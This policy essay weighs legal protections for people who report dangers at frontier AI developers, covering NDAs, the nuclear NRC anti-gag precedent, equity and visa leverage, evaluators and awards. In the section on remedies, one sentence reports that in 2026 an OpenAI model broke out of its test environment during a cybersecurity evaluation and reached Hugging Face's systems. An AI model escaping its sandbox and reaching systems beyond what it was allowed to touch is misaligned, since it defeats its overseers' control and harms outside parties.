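Suppose a researcher works at a nonprofit that tests models before release. Both the researcher and the nonprofit have signed NDAs with the developer. The researcher finds that a new model could help an amateur make a virus that might kill thousands of people. The developer has seen the result, considers the risk acceptable, and plans to release the model. Assume that this breaks no American law. The researcher wants to tell a government agency.

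The nonprofit could dismiss the researcher, and the developer could sue over the NDAs. A law might prevent one of these and not the other:

| Law | Protection from the nonprofit | Protection from the developer's NDAs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because the nonprofit is not a frontier developer | No, because the researcher is not the developer's employee |
| New York's section 740 | Probably not, because the danger comes from another company's activity | No |
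| EU directive | Yes, if the danger appears to breach the AI Act or defeat its purpose | Yes, on the same condition |
| British law | Yes, if the danger is "likely" and the agency is on the official list or the report meets the stricter conditions | Doubtful, because section 43J covers agreements with the worker's own employer |
| S.1792 and probably the defence bill amendment | Yes, if the developer seems to have responded inadequately | Doubtful |
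| Great American AI Act draft | Unclear | Doubtful |

S.1792 defines an employer as whoever pays the person for their work. If a nonprofit pays a researcher to test a developer's model, the nonprofit could not punish the researcher for a protected report, but the researcher would have no clear claim against the developer. The developer could also still sue the nonprofit or withhold its next model, and a researcher loyal to the nonprofit might stay quiet to avoid that.

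The EU directive handles this problem much better. It also protects organisations that a whistleblower works for, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. The directive would probably not help if the developer declined to sign a new agreement.

The House draft would require licensed auditors to tell the US attorney general within seven days of determining that a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This duty would not apply if a developer followed the rules but still released a dangerous model.

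The result also depends on how the developer arranged the work. If it had hired the researcher directly as an independent contractor, New York's statute would protect the report to the agency, and S.1792 would protect it if the developer had responded inadequately. SB 53 still would not protect it unless a court decided the contractor was an employee.

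## Which remedies would work at frontier AI developers

A remedy that works in finance or medicine may fail at a frontier AI developer if it depends on something the AI industry lacks. Six features of the industry matter most:

- Many of the feared harms break no law, so a rule about reports of violations would miss them.
- No American agency has general charge of AI safety, so a protected report may reach nobody who can act on it.
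- Employees hold much of their wealth in company equity, which an employer can threaten without going to court.
- Many employees are foreign citizens whose visas depend on their employer.
- Outside evaluators learn about dangers through contracts with a developer that does not employ them.
- Some details of a danger would help attackers or rivals.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

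### Comanche Peak and the nuclear rule

The closest precedent is in nuclear power, where the danger was physical and the regulator employed engineers who could judge it. Joseph Macktal was an electrical foreman at Comanche Peak, a plant under construction in Texas. He complained to the Department of Labor that the builder, Brown & Root, had forced him to quit because he questioned its quality controls. In January 1987 the company settled for $35,000, of which $20,000 went to his lawyers (Peterson, *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment*, 1989).

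In return, Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily before the board considering the plant's licence. If the board summoned him, he had to tell Brown & Root at once and take all reasonable steps to avoid testifying, according to *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (Taylor, 1990). The agreement came to light only after the board had finished its hearings in July 1988.

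In December 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, found no violation of federal law or its own rules. Around that time a Senate subcommittee was looking into the matter, and it documented a $30,000 payment by Gibbs & Hill, a second contractor at the plant, to another employee. But in April 1989 the NRC told the industry that such agreements were unacceptable. It gave companies until 31 July to report any they had, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers Silence Probed* (1989). Brown & Root replied that Macktal had had ample opportunity to give the NRC safety information before he signed (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers Paid Not to Testify*, 1989).

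Companies initially found more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or questionable wording. Some of these agreements had settled ordinary lawsuits unrelated to whistleblowing law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then proposed a ban (*Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission*, 1989). It received 43 comments, 36 of them opposed, and adopted a simplified version in March 1990.

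The version for power plants, 10 CFR 50.7(f), forbids any term in an employment-related agreement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from giving the NRC information. This covers information about possible violations or any other matter within the NRC's responsibility, so an employee can report a hazard without identifying a broken rule.

Several of the NRC's answers to its critics apply to AI too. When companies worried about proprietary information, the NRC replied that it already had rules to protect it, and that employers should ask employees only to tell the agency when something might be proprietary. Critics also suggested allowing some restrictions as long as another channel stayed open. The Secretary of Labor had just refused to uphold a Gibbs & Hill settlement of this kind, which let an employee take every safety concern to the NRC and barred him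 only from volunteering as a witness. The NRC decided that it could not reliably separate harmless restrictions from harmful ones, and banned them all.

The NRC also held plant owners responsible for their contractors, because contractors had written the agreements that started the affair. It dropped a plan to make owners review their contractors' settlements in advance, partly because Labor Department judges already had to read settlements of whistleblower complaints before closing a case.

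Macktal's case is weak evidence that the agreement hid a danger. When the NRC's technical staff interviewed him in September 1989, he raised no safety issues that were new to them. Investigators also found nothing illegal in how Brown & Root had negotiated with him. But the licensing board could not have known that his testimony would add nothing, and the NRC could tell only because its staff understood the plant. An agency without AI experts might ignore a serious warning or overreact to a minor one.

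The rule did not end the practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reminded licensees of the ban in *NRC Information Notice 98-33* (1998) because the Labor Department had made several companies amend their settlements over the years. This suggests that companies kept writing such terms and that reading the agreements caught some of them. Nobody appears to have measured whether workers reported more hazards after 1990.

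### A ban on impeding reports

Gitau and colleagues propose adding to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Their draft forbids an employer to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including by keeping an agreement that someone could reasonably read as a restriction. LawAI thinks it would be less controversial only to make such agreements unenforceable. That may be true, but employees would then have to find out for themselves that the agreement is unenforceable.

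The nuclear and SEC cases are good evidence that a ban gets companies to change their contracts without anyone having to find a silenced employee, but weaker evidence that more people then report. A copy of the SEC's rule would fail at AI developers unless lawmakers changed what it protects, because it covers only possible breaches of securities law. The bill's protection for warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" would fill much of this gap. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that it would probably still leave out fears about highly speculative future harms. This limitation matters because some of the most important warnings about AI are forecasts.

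The ban also needs an agency to receive reports and punish violations. LawAI suggests a designated office or hotline, and once considered the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security a natural choice if it continued to collect reports from frontier developers. Ganz and Koch add that the office needs technical expertise or ready access to it. They also want fixed deadlines for acknowledging and responding to reports, which EU law sets at seven days and three months respectively. An office that collected accounts of dangerous capabilities would be an attractive target for spies, so it would need strong security from the start.

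Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, but their draft applies it to retaliation, so lawmakers would have to extend it to contracts. If each signed contract then counted as one violation, a company whose 1,000 employees had all signed one could face a fine of up to ten times its annual revenue. No agency would impose that, so the threat would deter little. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by counting each contract template, rather than each signed copy, as one violation.

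A company could fairly object that "discourage" is vague, since even a reminder to protect model weights might discourage a nervous employee from reporting anything. The agency could respond by publishing approved wording and promising not to act against companies that use it and add no other obstacles to reporting. The ban would still let companies forbid leaks to rivals, and it would not by itself protect disclosures to the press.

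### Wording that employees can use

Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), federal agencies are already barred from using or enforcing an employee NDA that lacks a prescribed statement preserving employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general and use other whistleblower protections. The statement expressly mentions reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Whistleblower Protection and Nondisclosure Agreements*, the statement also applies to agreements made before the law took effect in December 2012.

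Fixed wording is easy to check, because an inspector only has to look for one paragraph, but a fast-growing AI company could still forget to include it. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which banned silence clauses in the industry it regulates, made this mistake. The NRC OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that some of the agency's agreements lacked the wording, and that it had not told employees hired before the law about their rights. The NRC emailed all 1,379 affected employees in December 2024, twelve years after the law took effect, and corrected a security form a year later.

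The federal requirement now largely exempts government corporations. The U.S. Senate's *Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026* (2026), a one-sentence bill from Senator Grassley, would extend the requirement to them.

In 1990 the NRC considered requiring a similar statement in nuclear agreements but decided against it. It doubted that the statement would help much, because the Gibbs & Hill settlement had contained one and still imposed an improper restriction, and because workers could already read on workplace posters that they could come to the NRC. This is a good argument against relying on a statement alone, but it gives little reason to leave one out when there is also a ban. By 1998 licensees were complying with the ban by adding such a statement to their agreements.

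The federal text is a poor model for AI companies in one respect. It refers to rights under "existing statute or Executive Order" without explaining them, much like a general saving sentence. An AI company's version should be more specific, as in this invented clause:

> You may give [named office] confidential information about a danger to the public from our models, even if we have broken no law. You do not need to ask us or tell us. We will not sue you, dismiss you or withhold your equity for doing so.

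A company could add this clause as soon as it found a suitable office willing to receive reports. The clause would also solve most of the trade secret problem. The federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law, but an employee with the owner's permission to disclose a secret generally does not need immunity. An employee might still be at risk if a report contained a business partner's secrets, because the company could not give permission to disclose those.

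### Telling people who have already signed

Rewording the contract does not help someone who left three years ago under the old one. The company would have to write to each current and former employee, identify the clause and explain what they may now do. The SEC has often had companies do this, and the lease experiments suggest that a specific explanation would help.

A company that writes to people bound by the clause and explains the law honestly might frighten them more, because it would have to admit that a court might enforce the clause against some public warnings. It can avoid this by releasing them from the clause instead. The release should be permanent and should bind any later owner of the company, which Google's assurance to DeepMind staff did not clearly do.

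Companies may also worry that former staff will read a release as permission to publish anything. They can state in the release letter that it covers criticism and safety warnings but not model weights, source code or instructions for an attack. Tracing former employees takes some effort, but a company that pays people in equity usually has a reason to keep their addresses.

### Equity and visas

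A ban on nondisparagement terms tied to vested equity would stop a company from making people promise not to criticize it in order to keep what they have already earned. The ban would have to cover more than cancelling equity, because a company could instead exclude people from share sales, as OpenAI's terms allowed.

The evidence comes from case histories, mainly those of OpenAI and D. E. Shaw. No study has estimated how many people such terms silenced.

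The ban would still allow a company to offer departing employees new money for a promise of silence, a trade that defenders of freedom of contract might say some would gladly make. Anyone who refused would keep their earned equity and lose only the new money, such as a $50,000 bonus, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Lawmakers would still need to protect safety warnings separately, because some people would take the bonus. A company could adopt this remedy on its own, as OpenAI largely did in 2024.

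The ban does not protect unvested equity, which an employee normally loses on dismissal and may not recover in court. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. They want the law to state that back pay includes equity, and note that a $600,000 payout would be negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

Judges may find it hard to value shares that have no public market. They could often avoid this problem by ordering the company to restore the equity and let it keep vesting.

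Visa holders are harder to protect, because an employer can end their right to stay in the country by dismissing them, long before a retaliation case reaches judgment. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report should count as retaliation, and that the government should then let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay where there is reasonable cause to believe the claim.

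Some people might file weak complaints to extend their stay. Requiring documents that show both the report and the employer's later action, as Gitau and colleagues do, should deter most of them. Only the federal government can grant permission to stay, but a company could promise to keep a whistleblower on its payroll until an independent investigator had finished, which would usually let them keep their visa during that time.

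### Who would pay for a warning

The SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average was about $5 million, though a few very large awards probably account for much of the total. A warning about a lawful danger produces no penalty to share with the whistleblower, so any reward would need another source of funding.

Congress could appropriate money for the fund or charge developers a levy. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the fund could make 60 awards of $500,000 annually. That levy would be less than 1% of revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's strictest duties. Fines for illegal contracts could add some money, but they would shrink as companies complied.

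The fund would also need a test for which reports to pay for. It could pay when the agency confirmed a serious danger it did not already know about, and the developer then changed the model, improved its security or delayed a release. The fund would have paid nothing for Macktal's information under that test.

Awards alone would have to be very large to make up for a threat to equity. The pump engineer from the earlier examples would give up $15,000 to get the warning out, but faced an expected loss of $520,000 when the company could cancel $1 million of shares. An award that the engineer had a 10% chance of receiving would have to exceed $5 million to change the decision. If the law first protected the shares, the expected loss would fall to $20,000, and an award of just over $50,000 would be enough, about a hundredth of the amount needed without that protection.

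Awards could attract many exaggerated warnings from people hoping for money. Studies of the False Claims Act are fairly reassuring about this, but they concern fraud, which investigators can check against invoices and bank records. Experts may disagree in good faith about a model's risk, so an award programme for AI would probably need more technical staff per report than the SEC does. Employees might also delay reporting a danger until it had grown enough to earn them a larger award. Fixed awards for the first useful report would reduce that temptation.

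Gitau and colleagues also suggest that a court could order a company to vest a dismissed whistleblower's equity early, and the prospect of this money might encourage reports, as SEC awards do. But it would reward only whistleblowers who had suffered retaliation and won in court. A company could also pay staff for reports through an independent fund, though employees might doubt that the fund would pay for a report that hurt the company.

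### Protecting safety communications by subject

The health-record rule lists which subjects are protected and who may be told about them, which avoids many arguments about whether someone broke the law. An AI version could protect communication about dangerous capabilities, safety test results, security failures, accidents and departures from a developer's published safety framework. It could bar developers from restricting such communication with designated agencies and safety bodies, even when it includes confidential material. Developers could still restrict public disclosure of weights, code and details that would help an attacker.

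This approach suits frontier AI well because it can let people hear a warning without giving them every detail. A hospital that found a model giving dangerous drug advice could publish the conversation. A researcher who found a way to make the model design a pathogen could give the method to the agency and tell the public only that the safeguard had failed.

AI developers have no equivalent of the certification that makes the health-record rule enforceable, but government purchasing could partly serve the same purpose. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, requires its contractors to ensure that their employment agreements do not discourage reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to a contract published by FindLaw. A government department that buys AI models could require the same for reports about those models. This would have little effect on a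 developer that did not need the government's business.

There is also little evidence that the health-record rule changed what people say. The rule lets vendors stop their own staff from speaking publicly, so a similar rule for AI would help a developer's customers more than its engineers. A developer could adopt much of it voluntarily by rewriting its terms of service and its access agreements with researchers.

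### Evaluators

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation that receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include a company that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract, whether or not it pays the evaluator. An evaluator could then sue the developer directly.

In finance, whistleblower protection similarly expanded to cover more workers. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 failed, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the law also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

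The nuclear rule covered contractors from the beginning, but only in agreements that affect employment. Commissioner James Curtiss reluctantly supported it and argued that its logic should extend to everyone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs safety information whether or not the person who has it is an employee. His argument would cover an evaluator's NDA with a developer. The NRC did not settle that it could fine contractors directly for retaliation until its *Clarification of NRC Civil Penalty Authority Over Contractors and Subcontractors Who Discriminate* (2007).

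Developers might respond to such a law by giving evaluators less access, which could leave the public worse off. They would have less reason to do so if the law protected only confidential reports to a government office. Requiring developers to accept independent evaluation would help more, because a company that needs an evaluator's report has less power to punish the evaluator for an unwelcome one. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which is a step in that direction, but the promise is voluntary and a developer can still choose its auditor.

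A company's safety staff also need protection when they report dangers as part of their job. Employers can argue that these researchers are only doing their work and are therefore not whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to protect such reports explicitly. Otherwise, the people a company pays to find dangers might have less protection than a colleague who comes across one by accident.

Developers can improve their agreements with evaluators without a law. They could let evaluators report serious danger confidentially to a named agency, and disclose who paid for the work and whether the company removed anything from the evaluation report.

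### Publishing the contracts

A company could put its standard employment, severance and evaluator agreements on its website. Job seekers could then see the terms before accepting an offer, and lawyers and journalists could point out bad ones. Publication would also help good employers stand out.

The best support for publicity as a remedy is that OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of *Vox* reporting them, though this is only one case and the terms were unusually harsh. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a 1989 proposal for nuclear companies to file their settlements in its public records would not significantly help it obtain safety information. But the NRC could ban bad terms itself and demand to see agreements. No agency does this for AI developers generally, so publicity matters more for them.

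A company might publish a harmless template and use harsher terms in private deals. This would be riskier if an executive had to certify each year that the published terms were complete, or state how many agreements departed from them and how. Individual settlements should stay private where publishing them would identify a victim of harassment. Companies should also let anyone who has signed a silence clause say so, as Anthropic has promised to do. Former employees could then expose a false certificate.

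### Going public when nothing else works

Journalists can reach people whom no agency will warn, but a public disclosure cannot be taken back. Gitau and colleagues would protect one in three situations:

- The person has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent and serious danger.
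- The person reasonably believes that a report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

In the same month, July 2026, Ganz and Koch advised against including protection for public disclosure in American law. They also wrote the first paper, with two co-authors and for the same organisations. They argued that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States, although it is international best practice. This argument is more about what legislators will accept than about whether the protection would work.

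Protecting disclosures to the press would not be entirely unprecedented. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights, so the statute for federal employees can protect such disclosures. Private employees rarely have this protection, however, and the AI bill might well lose supporters if it included it. If legislators have to choose, they should probably protect reports to an agency first.

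Without an agency that can evaluate dangerous models, however, the exceptions could apply in most cases, because an employee could reasonably argue that a report would be futile. Creating such an agency would therefore do more to keep sensitive details out of newspapers than refusing to protect people who talk to reporters.

The draft also fails to exclude from protection technical details that could help an attacker. It excludes classified information, but most of an AI company's dangerous secrets are not classified. A better condition would protect a disclosure only if it revealed no more than people needed to understand the danger. For example, someone could tell the public that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without publishing the prompts that produce that help.

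Defining a "reasonable time" would also help. The EU's three months might suit most reports but would often be too long for a warning about an imminent release, so the condition for imminent danger would have to cover such warnings. A developer could adopt all of this by contract, as the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked. The contract would prevent the developer from suing or dismissing the person who made the report, but it could not bind a business partner whose secrets were involved.

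### The remedies compared

The table rates the evidence that each remedy would get more warnings to the audience named, a harder test than whether companies would change their contracts.

| Remedy | Audience reached | Strength of evidence | Missing condition | Could a company act without a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on impeding | Agencies | Moderate for changing contracts, weak for reports | An agency with power to fine, and cover for lawful dangers | Partly, by removing the terms |
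| Fixed carve-out wording | Whoever the wording names | Weak, since nobody has tested it in NDAs | A capable office to name | Yes |
| Direct notice or release | Agencies, and the public if the release allows it | Moderate, from leases and noncompetes | A duty to trace and tell former staff | Yes |
| Cash awards | Agencies | Moderate for fraud, none for lawful dangers | Funding and a test of what deserves payment | Partly, through an independent fund |
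| No silence terms tied to vested equity | The public | Weak, from case histories | A rule that also covers the right to sell | Yes |
| Protected safety communications | Agencies and safety bodies, and partly the public | Weak, from one small study of the health-record rule | Certification or purchasing power | Mostly, for customers and researchers |
| Protection for evaluators | Agencies | Weak, from comparisons with other industries | A guarantee of continued access | Partly, through access agreements |
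| Publication of contract terms | Job seekers, journalists and regulators, who see the terms but not the hazards | Weak, mainly from OpenAI | A check that the published terms are complete | Yes |
| Public disclosure as a last resort | The public | Weak, since few studies have measured it | A US statute that limits dangerous detail | Yes, for the company's own claims |
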